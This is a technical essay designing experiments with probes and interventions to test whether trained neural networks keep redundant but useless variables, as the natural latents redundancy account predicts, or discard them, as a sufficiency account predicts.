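Preliminary evidence suggests that with a weaker match, the network eventually learns the rule but also keeps the shortcut, with separate groups of hidden units carrying each. If R behaves the same way, a brief accidental correlation early in training could leave R in the hidden layer long after R has stopped being useful. A probe would then find R, which would look like support for the redundancy account.

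### Separating copying from loudness

To separate the two explanations, the experimenter can vary copying and loudness independently. The label is S throughout, R is independent of it, and a single copy of R sits in one observable other than $X_1$:

| World | Strength of R relative to S before training | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| 64 copies of size 1 | 8 | R |
| 64 copies of size 1/8 | 1 | R |
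| One copy of size 8 | 8 | A constant |
| One copy of size 1 | 1 | A constant |

If copying protects R, networks trained in the two worlds with 64 copies should keep more of it than those trained in the two worlds with one. If R's strength protects it, networks trained in the worlds where R has strength 8 should keep more. The strict form of the sufficiency account predicts that R disappears in all four. Rescaling the copies also controls for chance correlations, because the gradient towards R in the second world is only $1/\sqrt m$ relative to S, the same as for a single digit.

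Many training pipelines rescale each input digit to a variance of 1 during preprocessing, which would inadvertently turn the second world back into the first and the third into the fourth.

We know how the comparison will turn out for one common type of network. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights, trained by stochastic gradient descent, makes the same predictions if we rotate all the inputs. The starting weights have no preferred direction, and each training step rotates along with the data. The hidden activations are unaffected for the same reason. Momentum and weight decay don't change this.

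A rotation can turn 64 copies of size 1 into one copy of size 8 and 63 digits that are always zero. The first and third worlds must therefore give the same results, apart from random variation between seeds, and so must the second and fourth. In this type of network, copying R can help preserve it only by increasing its overall size. In the second world, R should be exactly as easy to decode as a noise digit, so comparing the two is a useful check on the code.

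This is a difficulty for the redundancy account, which predicts that the network keeps R in the first world but gives no reason to expect this in the third, even though the training doesn't distinguish between the two. The account can only be right about copying in networks or training methods that break the symmetry, so the experimenter should include at least one of these.

A convolutional network is a natural choice because it applies the same weights to every patch. If its linear layer sums its results over all patches, R is $n$ times as strong as S before training, not $\sqrt n$ times. With 64 copies, each must then be divided by 64 to make R and S equally strong. This scaling is only approximately right with nonlinear units, so it is better to measure the variance from R and from S in the untrained network and adjust the scale until they match.

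Changing the optimiser also breaks the symmetry. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. With 64 copies of size 1, a unit's signal from R can therefore change eight times as much as with one copy of size 8. That would favour copied variables, but *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam-trained networks did better than those trained with stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with misleading simple features. The paper compared simple features with complex ones and did not vary copying, so its result doesn't settle what Adam would do with R. The optimiser should stay the same within each comparison.

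Flipping each copy independently at random also distinguishes copying from loudness, because a vote over many copies then identifies R more reliably than a single copy can, however loud that copy is. Adding independent Gaussian noise of a fixed size to every digit doesn't distinguish them. A rotation leaves the distribution of such noise unchanged, so one copy of size 8 is just as informative as 64 copies of size 1.

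The experimenter can also set random input digits to zero during training, a form of *dropout*. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, show that in linear regression this is equivalent to adding a penalty, which for each example is

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\sum_j x_j^2\beta_j^2$$

where δ is the probability of dropping a digit and $\beta_j$ is its weight. Suppose the output should contain R with coefficient $b$. With one copy, the sum is $b^2$ whatever the copy's size, because a louder copy needs a smaller weight. With $n$ copies sharing the work equally, it is $b^2/n$. So dropout makes a copied variable cheaper to use and gives no advantage to a loud one. Helmbold and Long (2016), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, prove that in deep ReLU networks, too, rescaling the inputs doesn't change how well the best solution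 under dropout performs, whereas under weight decay it can. Rescaling may still affect how quickly training gets there, and which of several equally good solutions it reaches.

Dropout makes R easier to use but doesn't make it useful, so it should matter most in the worlds where R has some correlation with the label. It can also increase the effect of that correlation. Whenever dropout removes the S digit, R is the only clue left, and if R matches the label 60% of the time, it provides 0.03 bits of information about the label. Runs with dropout therefore need a balanced training set even more than other runs do.

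## Measuring the representation and judging the two accounts

Any network that detects the dot reliably must hold S, so finding S in a trained network doesn't help us decide between the accounts. We need to compare how easily we can read R from the same network before and after training. This is difficult because each of the usual measurements can mislead.

### Probes and their ceiling

The linear probe that Hermann and Lampinen used is a sensible first tool, but in the main run, with 256 hidden units, it will decode R almost perfectly before training starts. The score then can't rise, and R could lose most of its strength before the score fell.

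Adding random noise to the activations before probing removes this ceiling. In the linear network with 100 hidden units and tiny starting weights, training left the variance of R at 0.0047 and raised that of S from 0.0006 to 1. If we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every unit, the best linear probe reads R correctly about 91% of the time, both before and after training. But the activations as a whole grew about tenfold during training, and if we scale the noise with them, to 0.5, accuracy after training is only 55%.

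Both figures are correct. The fixed-noise figure shows that training left R unchanged, while the proportional-noise figure shows that R is now weak relative to S. The two accounts differ on what training does to R, so fixed noise is the better choice for the main measurement.

Measurements made with fixed noise depend on the scale of the activations. If we multiply every hidden activation by ten and divide the output weights by ten, the network gives the same answers, but R becomes ten times stronger relative to the noise. The noise digits provide a check, because rescaling the layer strengthens them by the same factor. The experimenter should therefore count R as strengthened only if it has grown more than the noise digits have.

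A linear probe can also miss a variable that the hidden units encode. Suppose one hidden unit holds S and another holds whether R and S match. Together they determine R, but a linear probe trained with cross-entropy does no better than a constant guess, because no weighted sum of the two units lowers its loss. A probe with a small hidden layer recovers R perfectly. A simpler remedy is to train one linear probe on the images with a dot and another on the images without, since the second unit determines R within each group.

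Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for always using the probe that performs best, because a lower loss gives a tighter lower bound on the information in the representation. But a perfect probe would usually find the full bit about R in both the trained and untrained networks, which would make comparing them pointless. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction. A fixed type of probe and a fixed amount of noise are a workable substitute here, provided the experimenter chooses both before looking at any results.

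### Control tasks and baselines

A flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training probes to report it. Nothing in language predicts such labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They compared the results with accuracy on parts of speech, using the language model ELMo:

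| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely better at predicting parts of speech but much better at memorising. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe with low selectivity may have exploited spurious features.

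Selectivity depends on how easily the representation reveals which word is present, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the representation came from a model with random weights. Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity varied with the representation. A linear probe on an untrained version of the network reached 96.3% on parts of speech, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6 against 31.4.

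Two controls would suit the toy world. The first catches leaks in the code. The experimenter shuffles the values of R among the images and retrains the probe, which should do no better than chance on new images. When Sevetlidis shuffled the species labels in the photograph experiment, probe accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 0.4%, about what guessing among 277 species would give. The second control, which is closer to Hewitt and Liang's, assigns a random bit to each of the 16 patterns of four noise digits and trains a probe to predict that bit. If a probe learns this rule as well as it learns R, it is too flexible to be informative.

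Scores on the probe's own training images are uninformative in either case, because a linear probe on 256 units can usually fit any labelling of up to 257 images.

The untrained baseline also needs to start from the same pretrained word vectors as the trained network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense was no help. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses. These networks started from pretrained word vectors. When they started from random vectors instead, the figure fell to 63%. So most of the tense information came from the earlier training, and if the baseline had used random word vectors, we would have wrongly attributed that information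 to training on the inference task.

They also built an artificial task that resembles the toy world. The network saw two strings of letters and had to judge whether they began with the same letter. Half the strings, chosen at random, had a single "c" inserted somewhere after the first letter. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance, although less well in smaller networks. A useless variable can therefore remain readable without being copied, so the single-copy worlds are needed for comparison.

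### The share of the variance

Instead of training a probe, we can measure how much the activations move when R changes. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations for reddish and bluish images. The variance due to R is then

$$V_R = \tfrac14\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert^2$$

and dividing it by the total variance gives R's share. This needs no probe and has no ceiling. It also gives the ratio of R to a noise digit directly. In the linear network with eight copies, that ratio is 8 before training and 8 afterwards, whether the starting weights are large or small.

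However, a variable's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* reports that a network studied by Lampinen and colleagues computed an easy and a hard feature equally well, but the easy one accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Anyone who looked only at the main directions of variation would have missed the hard feature, even though computing it was half of the network's task. The same bias affects comparisons between networks, since a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature. A small share for R therefore doesn't mean that the network has discarded it, and a large share may only reflect how strong R was in the input.

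### Readable and used

A probe can find R in a layer even when nothing later in the network depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between the information that can be decoded from a representation and the information that later computations use. It recommends changing the variable inside the network to see whether the behaviour changes.

Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations when a feature was present and when it was absent. Adding or subtracting this difference flipped the network's answer about that feature. The hard feature needed a much smaller change, as expected from its smaller variance. In the toy world the corresponding vector is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, which equals $2r$ in the linear network. Adding it changes the output by $2(a\cdot r)$, which is zero once training has finished. The same operation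 with S should flip the answer, which would confirm that the method works.

Another approach is to remove the variable. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe on the language model BERT, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words, and compared this with deleting the same number of random directions:

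| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe for the start of a phrase was far more accurate than always guessing the more common answer, which would be right 59% of the time, yet removing the property did no damage. Across six properties, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with the damage from removing them.

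*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that an intervention must be complete, removing all of the targeted property, and selective, leaving unrelated information in place. Removing R is informative only if both conditions hold, and both are easy to check in the toy world. After the removal, a new nonlinear probe should fail to find R, and the probe for S should do as well as before.

A network can also use a variable that probes recover poorly, so a weak probe score doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the variable. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer image transformer trained to count up to ten objects. They used *activation patching*, which copies some of the activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another. In the middle layers, copying the activations at a single object's position from an image with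 two objects into an image with one changed the answer from one to two, yet probes recovered little about the count from those positions. In the last layers, probes exceeded 90% accuracy at those positions, but patching had no effect.

Patching needs care in the toy world. Replacing the whole hidden layer with the activations from an image of the other tint just reproduces the network's answer for that image. Replacing only half the units can change the output even when R never affects the answer for a real image, because R's effects through the two halves may normally cancel.

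Intervening on R is of limited use for the main question, because both accounts allow R to have no effect on the output of a perfect dot detector. *Representation biases* adopts a definition under which activity represents a variable only if we can decode the variable from it and changing it alters the behaviour as expected. If we required the second condition here, R could hardly count as represented in a network that solved the task, and we would be rejecting the redundancy account by definition. The fair criterion is whether we can decode R. Interventions are still useful for finding faulty runs. If flipping R changes the answers, R has probably become linked to the label by accident, and we don't need redundancy to explain why the network kept it.

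### Why mutual information doesn't help

Both accounts are stated in terms of mutual information, but in an ordinary network this quantity hardly ever changes during training. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if the inputs are discrete and the activation function is strictly increasing, a layer keeps all the information about the input for almost any choice of weights. In the world of ten coin flips, the layer has 10 bits of information about the input before, during and after training.

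Estimates from a sample can be misleading. If all the sampled activations are different, a naive estimate gives a full bit of information about R, but it also gives a full bit about a label assigned by coin flips. The estimated entropy of a layer can't exceed the logarithm of the sample size. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* illustrates this with 1,000 random binary vectors, whose estimated entropy began to fall below the true value at about eight dimensions. With 1,000 images the limit is 9.97 bits, which is slightly too low for the ten-flip world and far too low for the 34-bit version with extra noise.

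Dividing the activations into bins makes the estimates vary, but Goldfeld and colleagues showed that binned estimates track how tightly images of the same class cluster together rather than mutual information. They also showed that with small enough bins, the apparent compression in the original experiments disappears. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) calls the estimation in deterministic networks "problematic, if not futile". A wide bin would group reddish and bluish images together, so R would seem to have vanished when it was only small.

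In a research sprint that Wentworth supervised, for example, one team used the mutual information between layers to measure when two networks compute something in the same way. It trained some networks to return the first bit of a five-bit sequence, and others to return a bit chosen at random for each sequence. There are only 32 such sequences, so any layer that distinguishes all of them holds exactly 5 bits about the input, whatever the network has learned. The team counted two activation vectors as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001 per unit on average, so any variation in the results depended on which vectors this tolerance merged.

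The networks with the simple rule seemed able to discard somewhat more information, but the graphs were hard to interpret. The team concluded that its measurements were too far removed from its theory. One member later said that the team had chosen its thresholds more or less at random, although they could have mattered a lot.

Goldfeld and colleagues made the quantity meaningful by adding noise to every hidden layer during training as well as measurement. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 left the number of errors at about 50, the same as without noise, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. But estimating the total information takes a lot of computation. In one small experiment their theorem required four billion samples, although four million were enough in practice. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) instead used networks whose activations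 have low numerical precision, which makes an exact calculation possible. For a single coin flip, neither the full estimate nor low-precision activations are necessary, because a probe on noisy activations gives a lower bound in bits with very little computation.

### What each result would mean

The main measurement is a linear probe on noisy activations, scored in bits on new images. The experimenter should set the noise so that the probe reads R correctly about 80% of the time in the untrained network, which corresponds to 0.28 bits. This leaves room for the representation of R to become stronger or weaker with training. The experimenter then adds the same noise to the trained network's activations.

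The thresholds also have to be set in advance. A change that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that R is unchanged, since an experiment with too few seeds would give the same result. R therefore counts as unchanged only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies within 0.05 bits of zero. It counts as absent if both the linear probe and a small nonlinear one are at chance, which with 10,000 test images means an accuracy within about one percentage point of 50%. A trace of R too faint to detect through the noise might remain, but if the sufficiency account ruled out even that, it would be false of nearly every network.

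The table applies to the main run, where the label is S, the layer is wide and there is no weight decay:

| R after training | Redundancy account with the carry-over assumption | Sufficiency account with the minimality assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Wrong | Right, even in its strict form |
| Reduced but present | Wrong that R becomes easier to read | Right about the direction, wrong in its strict form |
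| Unchanged | Wrong: training added nothing | Wrong: training removed nothing |
| Strengthened, copied or not | Right about R, wrong about the reason | Wrong |
| Strengthened only when copied | Right | Wrong |

A wrong prediction counts against the added assumption about learning, not against the theorem behind it.

If R is absent but the probe still detects it in the network trained with R as its label, the carry-over assumption has failed. This is also the result we would least expect from the linear calculation.

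A reduction is harder to interpret because it could have several causes. If the measurement for the noise digits fell by the same proportion, the network discards useless variables in general, as the minimality assumption requires. If it did not fall, the cause is specific to R, perhaps a chance correlation with the label that training later undid.

The linear calculation predicts the unchanged row, in which R is still present but training has neither promoted nor suppressed it. This result would support neither account, because both assume that training acts on R, though in opposite directions.

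The last two rows differ only in how the copied variable compares with a single copy of equal strength. If both versions gain equally, the cause is strength or a leak from the label. If only the copied version gains, a risky prediction of the redundancy account has proved correct. That result requires a convolutional network, or something else that makes copying a variable different from strengthening it.

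### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter trains a convolutional network on the dot in two worlds. In one, R has 64 quiet copies. In the other it has a single copy, with the sizes adjusted so that R is equally readable in both before training. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Variable | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| R, 64 copies | 80% (0.28 bits) | 74% (0.17 bits) |
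| R, one copy | 80% (0.28 bits) | 61% (0.04 bits) |
| A noise digit | 80% (0.28 bits) | 62% (0.04 bits) |
| S | 80% (0.28 bits) | 99.9% (0.99 bits) |

The first column shows that R, the copied latent, was easier to read before training. This rules out the conclusion that the network learned R, even though the 74% score is well above chance. The result belongs in the second row of the decision table, because R neither became easier to read, as the redundancy account predicts, nor disappeared, as the strict sufficiency account predicts.

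But the network lost less of the readable information about R when R was copied (about 38%) than when it was not (about 87%). A single copy was preserved no better than noise. If the protection varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, its standard error over 30 seeds would be 0.9 points, so a difference of 13 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Neither account predicted this. It would support a weaker claim, that networks discard a useless variable less readily when the input contains many copies of it. The next step would be to train the network for longer. If the copied R also eventually fell to 61%, copying would only have delayed the loss.

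### Is the test fair?

The natural latents theorem does not apply to a dot detector, because a dot detector does not model its input. A defender of natural latents could give this reply to a bad result, but it is less convincing as a defence of the redundancy account, which is a claim about trained systems. Wentworth describes those systems very broadly, as distributed systems produced by local selection pressures, and a network trained by gradient descent seems to fit that description.

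If the defender narrowed the claim to systems that do model their input, the toy world could no longer distinguish it from the sufficiency account, because both accounts already predict that such systems keep R.

A narrower account would also have to specify which natural latents a system learns. Adragna, a commenter in the online discussion of the theory, illustrated this problem with a collection of dogs. All of them share whatever makes something a dog. The dogs in any subset also share something more, such as having three legs and grey fur, which gives the subset a natural latent of its own. Twenty dogs have over a million subsets, so no system could learn all of these latents, and the theory needs a principle for selecting among them. If that principle selects the latents that a system's objective rewards, the redundancy account becomes the same as the sufficiency account.

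In the basic toy world, the eight observables form 247 groups of two or more, and R is the natural latent of every group, so this problem doesn't arise. It would arise if the experimenter added latents shared by only some of the patches.

A defender of the redundancy account should find a two-stage version of the experiment harder to dismiss. The experimenter first trains the network to fill in hidden patches, so that it models its input and learns R because R is useful for the task. The experimenter then continues training on the dot label, which makes R useless. R should survive the switch if the redundancy account is right and fade if the sufficiency account is right. But networks may simply be slow to forget, so this test also needs a comparison. The experimenter could also teach the network a single noise digit in the first stage, until it is as readable as R, and then see which of the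 two lasts longer.

A defender of sufficiency could also blame any leftover R on incomplete training. No finite run can refute this unless the defender says how long training should take. With weight decay, however, we can calculate how fast a weight should shrink if it doesn't affect the loss. If R shrinks at that rate, decay is removing it and the loss has no effect on it. If R shrinks faster, the loss is also helping to remove it, and if it shrinks more slowly, something in training is maintaining it. Without decay, we can't make this prediction, so a defender who expects R to fade needs to specify when.

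Each side should therefore commit itself in writing before anyone trains a network:

| Possible excuse | Prediction that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| A classifier does not model its input | Whether R will strengthen in this network and, if the account doesn't cover it, a named system where R earns nothing but will still strengthen |
| Another natural latent was the relevant one | The division into observables, the latent and the layer |
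| R was there in a form the probe couldn't read | The type of probe that will find it |
| Training had not finished | How many bits of R will remain after 1, 3 and 10 times the planned number of steps |
| The layer was too wide | The width at which R will disappear |

The third excuse is easier for defenders of the redundancy account to use than it may seem, because the account's theorems cover how much information a latent carries but not how a network encodes it. Wentworth has acknowledged this gap. But if defenders relied on this excuse, no result could refute the account, because nearly every network, trained or not, holds the full bit in some form.
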